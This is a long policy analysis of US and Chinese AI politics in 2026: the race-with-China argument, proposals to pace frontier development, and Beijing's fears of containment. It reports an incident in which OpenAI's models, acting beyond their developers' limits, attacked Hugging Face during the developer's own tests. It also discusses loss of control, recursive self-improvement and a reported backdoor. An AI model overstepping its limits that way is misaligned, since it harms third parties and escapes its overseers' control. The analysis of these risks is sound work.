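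The incidents were a limited form of loss of control. The models acted beyond the boundaries their developers had set, though the companies could still stop them. No outsider had stolen the models or tricked them into misbehaving, so the incidents don't fit the usual idea of misuse. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like.

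Late that month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders and chief scientists of the largest laboratories, published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Clark reprinted the full text in *Import AI 467*. The signers wrote that their companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. They argued that society might then need to buy time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

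The letter's signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown or specify a method. They presented their request as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", using the administration's own controls as a reason for it to do more. Opponents of acknowledgment had feared this sort of escalation. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

### The words officials chose

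The administration responded in the same terms it had used in June. In late August Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent previewed an agenda for talks with China that reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a goal he had described in similar terms after the May summit. Reuters reported that American officials wanted to discuss monitoring "AI-directed cyberattacks" and had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information.

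These terms imply that the danger comes from an enemy. Keeping models away from "non-state actors" would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models were in OpenAI's possession at the time. "Cyberattack" accurately describes the damage but omits that no human ordered it. "National security" assigns the problem to agencies that are used to acting in secret.

The Center for American Progress reads Bessent's phrase more generously, as a possible indirect first step toward discussing loss of control. Officials may also have preferred familiar words because they already had powers to deal with the threats those words describe. The Justice Department can prosecute hackers, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports. No agency had an obvious power to deal with a model that attacks someone during its developer's own tests.

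The June order did little to fill that gap. Its framework focuses on the weeks before a model's release and, like China's generative AI rules, mostly does not cover work inside the laboratory. By September, state attorneys general had begun investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but it was unclear whether the federal government was investigating.

### Did silence prevent regulation?

The administration's allies had feared that acknowledging catastrophic risk would lead to burdensome rules. In June 2026 the government imposed burdensome controls on frontier models anyway, without acknowledging the risk. Mythos had proved capable of something alarming, companies had complained, and the Commerce Department acted within weeks.

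The controls were no gentler than the laws the industry had fought. California's vetoed SB 1047 at least defined the harm it was meant to prevent and specified the precautions developers would have to take. Lutnick gave no reason for removing a product that, by Anthropic's count, had hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic said that applying his standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The exemption for open models adds to the problem because it frees most leading Chinese models from a review that American companies face.

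Defenders of silence can argue that it limited the damage. The order covers hacking ability but not bias, jobs or the many other harms that worry regulators. Lutnick could cancel his controls with one letter, whereas a statute would have stayed in force until Congress changed it. And because no official declared AI a threat to humanity, Congress had no presidential finding on which to base a permanent agency. Someone who mainly fears a lasting bureaucracy may accept 18 days of disruption to avoid one.

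It is harder to show that silence was the cause. The administration focused on hacking because Mythos was good at it, and might have done the same after a franker statement. Franker statements under Biden had not led Congress to pass a frontier AI law. The controls were narrow only in subject. They applied to all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, and Anthropic's promises extend to models it has not yet built. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that volatility in US policy undercut global safety and governance. Controls that the White House sees as reversible can look to a company like a ban that may return at any time.

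The controls may not stay outside Congress either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that a government unwilling to consider broader safety rules may have only one-off private orders to use, which leave everyone guessing about the threat. Those orders have given critics a new reason to want a law. Anthropic responded to the ban by asking for a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process for blocking unsafe models. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Members have already introduced bills, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act.

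## September 2026: the argument that America would lose the race

Supporters of these bills face an objection that has little to do with bureaucracy. Many people in Washington believe that if America slows down, China will take the lead in AI, and they see official talk of catastrophe as a step toward slowing down. Politicians usually make this argument in pieces. Put together, it runs like this:

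1. The United States leads China in frontier AI, but only narrowly.
2. If the president officially said that AI could cause a catastrophe, Congress, courts and voters would press American companies to slow down.
3. China would not slow down, whatever America did.
4. The American admission would therefore hand China the lead.
5. A Chinese lead would be more dangerous to Americans than the risk the president had admitted.

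By this argument, even a well-written rule that companies hadn't captured would be a mistake if it slowed only one side.

People who make this argument often add some smaller claims. A presidential warning might frighten the investors who pay for chips and data centers, put off customers at home and abroad, and give people who live near a planned data center another reason to fight it.

### How the race story took hold

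Many Americans took the 2017 plan by China's State Council to lead the world in AI by 2030 as a challenge. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that China had the talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China the following year. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a Manhattan Project-scale program to reach AGI first.

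Trump called DeepSeek's success in January 2025 a "wake-up call", and the White House put the words "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan that July. Basu suggests that the story of an AI race suits Trump's instincts unusually well because it offers a contest with China that America is currently winning, a booming stock market, and new data centers and power plants as visible signs of growth.

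### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news site, that if the Chinese "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He also said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if Beijing won. In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

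That same week, Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI's current path could lead to human extinction, and one of the company's researchers resigned. On Saturday, September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities.

Amodei's call to slow AI development was a reversal. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, he already considered AI an existential risk in January, but thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He had therefore accepted a large part of the race argument.

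Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he thought a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe.

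He proposed three steps:

- Embedded evaluators. Each company would give outside experts the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not anyone else did.
- Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
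- Global coordination. The United States and its allies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. He also insisted that America could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. To protect that lead, he asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. Stan (2026) reported these demands and China's angry response in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

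By Saturday night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also told Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's public share offering until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed and has called the risks overblown. He has an obvious interest, since a slowdown would reduce demand for his chips, but Amodei has one too. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. The company had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may have less to lose from a slower race than one trying to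 catch up.

### Trump, Johnson and Sacks reply

Trump first answered on Sunday, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins." He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" he did not name, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

By Monday he was offering no guardrail except himself. The news agency AFP reported that in the six posts that included the word "hoax", he compared fears of an AI takeover to global warming and the investigation into his links with Russia. He called opponents of AI "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and wrote that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. The same day he phoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference, and assured the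 audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over."

Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The question was fair, but its premise conflicts with David Sacks's theory that Anthropic wants rules in order to shut out competitors, since the same rules are unlikely to both protect Anthropic's market and bankrupt it.

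House Speaker Mike Johnson made the race argument more carefully. He told CNN on Sunday that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". On NBC he said that the country needed safety measures "to ensure that AI doesn't run away", but that losing its edge over China would also threaten national security. Phifer (2026) reports in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* that Johnson was willing to recall the House "if we had a solution". He doubted there was one, because the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and Congress knew less about the technology than they did. He preferred that the companies take responsibility, and noted that they could halt their work at any time.

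Sacks, who by then co-chaired Trump's council of science advisers, had said much the same. He told Amodei and Altman that if the unreleased models were frightening enough, they should "go ahead" and slow down, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

This reply is hard to reconcile with the race argument. If the leading American companies slowed down by choice, China would gain as much ground as if Congress had ordered them to. Someone who believed that nothing else would matter after a Chinese win should have urged Amodei to keep going. Perhaps Johnson and Sacks didn't expect the companies to slow down, or thought a voluntary slowdown would be easier to reverse than a law. The second explanation is reasonable, but it would mean that they mainly object to regulation rather than to losing ground.

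Sacks was also wrong that the companies needed nobody's permission. Each could slow down alone, but agreeing with competitors to do so might break antitrust law. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment adds that a slowdown would reduce the risk only slightly if even one major developer refused to join.

On September 29 Trump and members of his cabinet met AI executives at the White House. Johnson told the press afterward that the meeting would go down as one of the most historic ever held (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). That fall the White House also produced an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei said recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. So the administration came to support part of Amodei's remedy, though Trump had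 earlier called the danger a hoax.

### The November plan

On November 30, Amodei outlined a law to slow frontier development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

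He again rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He and Bessent agree on this but disagree about whether America can slow down somewhat and still win.

The proposals met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", Terry (2026) wrote in the conservative magazine National Review (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The objection that America would lose the race had already appeared in September, when Leavy (2026) praised Trump's instincts on the subject in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

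Karpf objected for different reasons. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but he did not want the industry to police itself, and he thought society had already entrusted Amodei with too much power. The November plan partly addresses his concerns because it would put the limits into law.

### How long is the American lead?

Sacks put the gap at three to six months in June 2025. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to fourteen months.

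These figures are dated because the field moves quickly, and they compare only models that outsiders can test. American companies have kept some of their strongest models to themselves, so the gap between laboratories' internal models may be wider. A single number also leaves out differences between capabilities. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much, and for how long. A country could trail in writing software and still be better at putting robots in factories.

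The difference in computing capacity is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centers in China, had about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power than Nvidia's for the same work.

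This compares two sites, not two countries, so it doesn't mean China has 7 percent of America's total. Still, computing capacity matters more as AI takes over research, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers at once. The first claim in the race argument therefore needs qualifying, since America's lead looks narrow in months of model quality but wide in the chips needed to extend it.

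Amodei's own numbers give a rough limit on how long America could slow down alone without losing its lead. If America is seven months ahead and China keeps its present pace, one wait of 60 to 90 days would use up roughly 30 to 40 percent of the lead. Three such waits, each imposed before a new generation of models, would take six to nine months and might use up all of it. The extra "year or two" that he wanted in September is longer than the whole lead, so America would fall behind if it slowed that much alone.

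His claim that pacing need not end America's lead therefore depends on chip controls or an agreement slowing China too. Those who make the race argument are right to press him on this. Their case is weaker when they treat any delay as a defeat, because America can delay briefly and still lead.

China's progress may also depend partly on America's. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of more capable American ones, a technique called distillation. In its post on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic asks policymakers to disrupt Chinese "distillation attacks". If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, slower American progress would give them less to copy. They have other sources of progress, though, so the effect might be small.

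Anthropic also says that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if America first secures its advantage in computing. By this argument, the lead is a reason to negotiate rather than to avoid the subject. Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors, but so would other American AI companies, including those that oppose pacing.

### Does admitting a risk force anyone to slow down?

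Events in September gave some evidence that admitting the risk creates pressure to act. The day after Amodei's essay, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for "decisive action" to slow AI development and noted that the chief executives themselves had acknowledged the need for it. Opponents would make even more use of such an acknowledgment from a president.

But many people have acknowledged the danger without slowing down. Amodei did so in January. Johnson told a national television audience that AI might run away and, almost immediately, that America must keep its edge. In July, Xi asked for measures against loss of control without asking any Chinese company to slow down. Bessent himself said in November that the two countries would keep competing on AI but had to work together to reduce its risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed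 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Amodei had acknowledged the risk all along, and he changed his position between January and September because of faster progress and an alarming incident. Such events create pressure for action whatever the government says. OpenAI's models would have attacked Hugging Face whether or not the president believed in the danger, and people would still have demanded action. Silence can still protect the government after an incident, because opponents cannot quote an earlier official warning and ask why nobody acted on it.

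### Investors, customers and neighbors

Stocks fell on Monday, September 14. ABC News connected the fall to the prospect that fewer data centers would reduce demand for chips and construction materials. This supports the fear that warnings cost money. But the warnings came from the companies, and the president was denying them the same day. One morning's trading is also weak evidence of whether investors would keep paying for AI over several years.

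Anthropic seems to think investors would buy its shares despite the warnings. According to Karpf, the company was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market while its chief executive was warning of a possible catastrophe. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, but he cited safety rather than nervous investors.

The effect on customers is more speculative. A careful hospital or foreign ministry might delay buying a product that the American president had called potentially catastrophic, or choose a Chinese one instead. But in June the government, without acknowledging any catastrophic risk, forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. For a business that depends on a model, losing it overnight is surely worse than hearing the president warn about its risks.

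Opposition to data centers was already strong. State lawmakers were introducing restrictions at a record pace, as *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* reported, and residents were complaining about electricity costs, water use and noise. Earlier in the year, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had ordered developers seeking state permits to make binding commitments on issues such as energy costs and the environment. People could have these complaints without believing that AI could escape control. A presidential warning might bring opponents some new allies, but Trump's denials had not lowered electricity bills.

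### Would China slow down?

Beijing rejected Amodei's call at once, but this is only weak support for the race argument. Amodei had asked for a slowdown and tighter chip controls together, so from Beijing's point of view the offer was to slow down and stay behind. We can infer little from its refusal about how it would answer an equal offer.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be prepared to threaten China's trade to get a mutual agreement. Whether or not the threat would work, he treats Beijing's position as dependent on the terms. Scott Singer, writing with Leicht, similarly thinks China's refusal probably reflects the current rivalry and could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

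The best support for the claim that China won't slow down is that a slowdown would be hard to verify. Singer says that the science of verifying what an AI company is doing is at an early stage, and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Without good tools, each government would have to take the other's word for any slowdown, and a cautious official on either side would assume that the other was cheating. That is a reason to build the tools, as the employees' open letter asked in July, but until they exist, each side also has a reason to keep going.

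China may not be in the same race as America. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge University researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence. The government's policies concentrated on spreading AI through the economy, the aim of its "AI+" campaign. This finding agrees with Scott Kennedy's account of Beijing's priorities and conflicts with Daniel Remler's view that China would have pursued AGI if it had had the chips.

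Some Chinese companies do have the larger goal. DeepSeek says it wants to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. The state's language has also become more competitive. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and singled out the hacking abilities of American models. His remarks show that the government is worried about a rival's weapons, but that worry would make sense whether China was trying to catch up or to reach superintelligence first.

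The size of the gap between American and Chinese models may matter more to the race argument than Beijing's intentions. If Chinese models reach each level of ability about seven months after American ones, China will have very powerful systems soon after America does, whatever its leaders call their goal. So Washington cannot assume that a long American slowdown would be safe just because Beijing talks mostly about factories. A short slowdown could worry Washington less, since China would need time to catch up before it could take the lead.

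### Which danger is greater?

Bauschard accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to defend themselves. But he finds the case that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would suddenly matter so little.

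The usual answer is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, could quickly turn a small lead into one so large that the rival's factories and alliances would no longer matter. This is the most serious argument for Bessent's position, but it also undermines that position, because Amodei expects the same process to outpace people's ability to understand and control AI systems. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

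An uncontrolled system would endanger the country that built it, probably before any other. In July an American company's models attacked an American-based platform without Chinese involvement. Americans could end up at the mercy of something they did not choose if China won the race, but also if the United States lost control of its own systems.

People who think loss of control is very unlikely have a reasonable answer to this. They can accept that it would be terrible and still think that the Chinese danger deserves more weight, because it is much more probable. The disagreement can be written as a comparison. Slowing down is worthwhile if

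(fall in the chance of catastrophe) × (harm of catastrophe) > (rise in the chance of a Chinese lead) × (harm of a Chinese lead).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent but raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 20 percent to 40 percent. Slowing down would then be worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than four times as bad as a Chinese lead. If the chance of catastrophe were only 0.2 percent and slowing down would halve it, the catastrophe would have to be more than 200 times as bad. Someone who thinks it would kill everyone might still favor slowing down, but most politicians would not.

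Bessent's remarks concern how much harm a Chinese lead would do. If nothing else would matter after a Chinese win, a Chinese lead would be about as harmful as a catastrophe, and slowing down fails the test even in the first example. Trump and Huang instead dispute the probability of a catastrophe. Neither has given a figure, but "hoax" implies a probability of about zero, which is hard to defend after the July attack. The better argument for a low estimate is that the attack injured nobody and OpenAI could still stop its models.

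In his November essay, Amodei objects to treating the probability as a fixed number. He compares that approach to rolling dice, and argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. If his opponents expect American companies to avoid a catastrophe by being careful, they need to explain why those companies would stay careful after their government had told them that winning mattered more than anything else.

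## August–November 2026: Beijing's fear of containment

In his September essay, Amodei called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China. This confirmed the suspicion of many Chinese officials and commentators that agreeing with Washington about the dangers of frontier AI would give it new grounds for containment. Some who hold this view also say that AI could escape human control.

### What Beijing could lose

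If Xi and Trump signed a statement that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, Washington could cite Xi's signature whenever it restricted chips. It now defends the controls on national security grounds, which Beijing dismisses as an excuse. If both governments agreed that the most capable models might kill people on a large scale, the chips that train them would start to look like equipment for enriching uranium. China could still object to America controlling the supply, but it would have accepted that the technology is dangerous. The admission may not weaken China's position much, because Washington has restricted chip sales since 2022 without it.

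A serious agreement would also need a way to check what each side's models can do. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A country that is behind has good reason to resist, because test results would show its rival how far behind it was and in which skills, and anyone who obtained the weights would have the model itself.

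Yet Chinese companies give away the weights of many of their models, including three of the best known of summer 2026: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers. In a September essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, Zhou Li reports that K3 ranked fourth in a comparison of 189 models. He adds that such models cost much less to use than comparable closed American ones, in some cases less than a tenth as much.

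Releasing model weights openly suits a country short of chips, because customers supply much of the computing power. Official talk of catastrophe would threaten this practice more than any other, since nobody can recall an open model. The leading American laboratories keep their best models closed, so a rule against releasing weights would mainly affect Chinese companies. It would also affect some American ones, including Meta, which published an open-weight version of its strongest model in August.

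An agreement to slow down that bound both countries equally would still favor the United States, because it would preserve the American lead for as long as it lasted. Beijing worries about this now, as it did in 2023, when Chinese companies were much further behind.

Chinese writers also ask who would define the danger. An essay published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents American technology giants as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. In October, the state broadcaster's article *Picking the "Low-Hanging Fruit" of China-US AI Cooperation* (CCTV News, 2026, in Chinese) made a similar point. It says Americans ask whether AI could devastate human society, while the Chinese side cares about specific harms from AI in use. The two sides could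 therefore agree to prevent "major risks" while meaning different things by the term. The article adds that few Chinese people take part in the Western AI safety community, and that rules written under American leadership without China would be hard to apply worldwide.

### Grounds for the suspicion

Washington has given China reasons to be suspicious. The Biden administration restricted chip sales while saying it wanted the largest possible lead. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, instead described a policy of selling China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". According to openDemocracy, the remark recalled the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to accept the opium trade. Neither policy offered much to Beijing, which wanted its own chips.

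A former Biden official recalled in ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the American proposal for AI talks a "cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy with chip export controls. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Chinese officials who watched Washington invoke national security to justify blacklists and export controls "clearly fear" that AI safety could become a similar tool.

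Accusations of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, added to the suspicion. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. In September the administration issued a cybersecurity warning about distillation, according to the Center for American Progress.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry called such proposals a double standard and "AI hegemonism", as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The ministry also denied that distillation had taken place on an industrial scale, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026).

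Outsiders find it hard to settle the question because they can't easily tell from a finished model where its skills came from. Even without proof, the charge makes Chinese success look like theft and gives American companies and officials a reason to cut off access. Some Chinese companies probably do learn from American models, since the technique is cheap and well known, but that would not make the rest of their progress fake.

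Anthropic is at the center of these complaints because it talks about catastrophe more than any other American laboratory and also campaigns for controls on China. In 2025 it blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services on national security grounds. On May 14, 2026, when Beijing and Washington were about to agree on a new AI dialogue, it published a policy paper urging tougher measures to slow China's AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed". A Chinese official who had read the policy paper would have seen Amodei's September essay as the same policy with a safety argument added.

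Xie Hui, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, argues in the Chinese-language commentary *The "China AI Threat" Theory* (Xie, 2026) that warnings about a Chinese threat serve to justify limits on Chinese technology, and that the wish for limits makes the warnings seem more necessary. Xie asks whether people judge the risk by how a country uses a technology or by which country owns it. He points out that Anthropic itself has worked extensively with American national security agencies.

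Chinese officials had a more direct reason to distrust American models. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that Beijing publicly championed open AI but privately feared Mythos, a closed model with powerful hacking abilities that China could not access. A joint statement about dangerous AI that left Mythos in American hands would do little for China's security and might help America keep its advantage.

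Beijing has also cited security to justify its own restrictions. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Meanwhile, Washington was restricting imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and considering extra security reviews of Chinese models. Xiao warns that such moves could undermine the dialogue both governments had agreed to restart.

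### The Yuyuan Tantian post

On August 30, 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, set out terms for the AI talks expected before Xi's visit to Washington. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says Beijing often uses the account to signal official thinking. The post is therefore a better guide to the government's position than an ordinary commentary, though officials could disown it more easily than a Foreign Ministry statement.

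One condition was that both sides jointly distinguish "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition". This addresses the fear of containment. If Washington alone decided what counted as a threat, it could classify any successful Chinese model as one. A shared definition would limit what Washington could demand in the name of safety.

Agreeing on the line would be difficult. A model like Mythos falls on both sides because it helps both defenders and hackers. Chips are even harder to classify, because the same data center can train a model for hospitals or for hacking. The Center for American Progress notes that Chinese writers define loss of control in many ways and that a government can always find reasons to reject a definition, but it still thinks a narrow, agreed definition is the right place to start. It also cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation"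 of abilities that could do serious harm, which suggests that Beijing was prepared to accept some limits.

The other condition was that America prove its rules worked on its own companies before asking anything of Chinese companies. The post asked whether Washington should first investigate companies like Anthropic, publish how it identifies dangerous models, and subject those companies to third-party audits. Bloomberg reported that the post also accused Claude of overstepping limits on user data and of covert monitoring.

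According to the Center for American Progress, Washington had already met most of this condition. It had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of a third. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The administration's framework for new releases was tougher on American companies than on Chinese ones because it exempted open models.

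The case is weaker on disclosure. The framework was still secret, so no foreign government could check whether it treated companies equally, and the Illinois audits were more than a year away.

The condition would also be awkward for Beijing. If China cannot accept outside access to its own models, as Chatham House says, it is asking for audits that its companies might refuse. Each country could partly solve this by having domestic auditors inspect its own companies and sharing only the conclusions, but then each government would have to trust the other's auditors. Chinese companies also disclose little. Thorbecke cites a finding by the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any model in the past year.

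Talks went ahead in September although the American framework was still secret. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told CCTV News that time was very short, so the two sides mostly stated their positions and left specific issues for November. Beijing's terms were probably an opening position, though it could say it had kept to them because the post had asked for proof only before any "substantive" discussion.

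### Chinese reactions to the call for a slowdown

Two weeks after the post, Amodei published his essay. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the party-run nationalist newspaper Global Times quoted an expert who called the essay's rhetoric about China "hostile" and "groundless", and the Foreign Ministry spoke of fearmongering. On September 16 the newspaper went further, arguing in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused shared the goal of containing China.

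Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the newspaper that leading companies want everyone to slow down when staying ahead gets harder. He predicted that no company would really slow down, though all of them wanted the others to. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. As evidence of American anxiety, the article cited Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent.

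Global Times was right that Amodei wanted to preserve America's lead, as he wrote in his essay, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson and Bessent opposed a pause for fear of losing ground to China. But it treated both positions as containment, which means slowing the other side down. Amodei's request for tighter chip controls fits that description, while Johnson's argument against a moratorium was ordinary competition, an attempt to stay ahead by moving faster. Using the term for both made the charge impossible to disprove, since any American position on the speed of AI would confirm it.

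The three experts the article quoted on the American debate work on telecommunications or trade, and it did not address whether the risk was real. Li's theory that the warnings were an excuse resembles Trump's posts from two days earlier, which called the same warnings a hoax and, like the party's newspaper, told readers that the alarm over AI was a cover for something else.

In November the Carnegie Endowment published a fuller study of Chinese opinion, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026). It compared official statements and state media editorials with Chinese technology and business journalism, and drew on conversations with people in China's AI policy community. Sheehan and Zhuang concluded that the community mostly met the idea with skepticism rather than rejection. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Much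 of the business coverage only reported what various Americans had said.

The study also describes how Beijing responded to earlier American proposals. In June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 AI company employees had said that safety might require slower AI development. Chinese media gave this some coverage, but the government made no official statement. The government did respond within days to Amodei's essay, which also attacked the Chinese Communist Party. Sheehan and Zhuang find that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Americans talk about China, and say the party will always answer an attack on itself before it answers a proposal.

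This is good evidence that the official anger was about containment rather than slowing down itself. It isn't conclusive, because Amodei's essay was also much bigger news than the employees' letter.

Sheehan and Zhuang also report that some influential people in China's policy community privately expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing. They don't say how many, and people willing to talk to an American think tank may be unusually open to cooperation. Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider community "is in no way embracing pacing". Still, someone who doubts a plan because of who wrote it or because it seems impractical might support a different plan, and state media editorials alone would not show this.

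### The Qiushi essay

On November 16, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, Qiushi, the party's main theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan on how to meet the challenges of governing AI worldwide. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even create major risks that threaten human survival.

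The warning comes at the end of a paragraph on dangers that cross borders. The essay first mentions fake recordings of politicians and automated attacks on city water and power systems in several countries during 2026. It then turns to autonomous weapons whose errors could quickly escalate a conflict, and calls the threat to survival "more alarming" than these. It says no country can manage such dangers alone.

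This went well beyond what Xi had said in July, when he asked for measures against loss of control without describing the consequences. It also went beyond the journal's earlier coverage of the subject. On July 24, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Qiushi's website ran a commentary on who should take the blame for AI slipping out of control. The commentary called the risk real and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely. But it also quoted a prominent skeptic and blamed the incident on America's market-first approach to AI, a kind of accusation Beijing had given little emphasis in 2023 and 2024.

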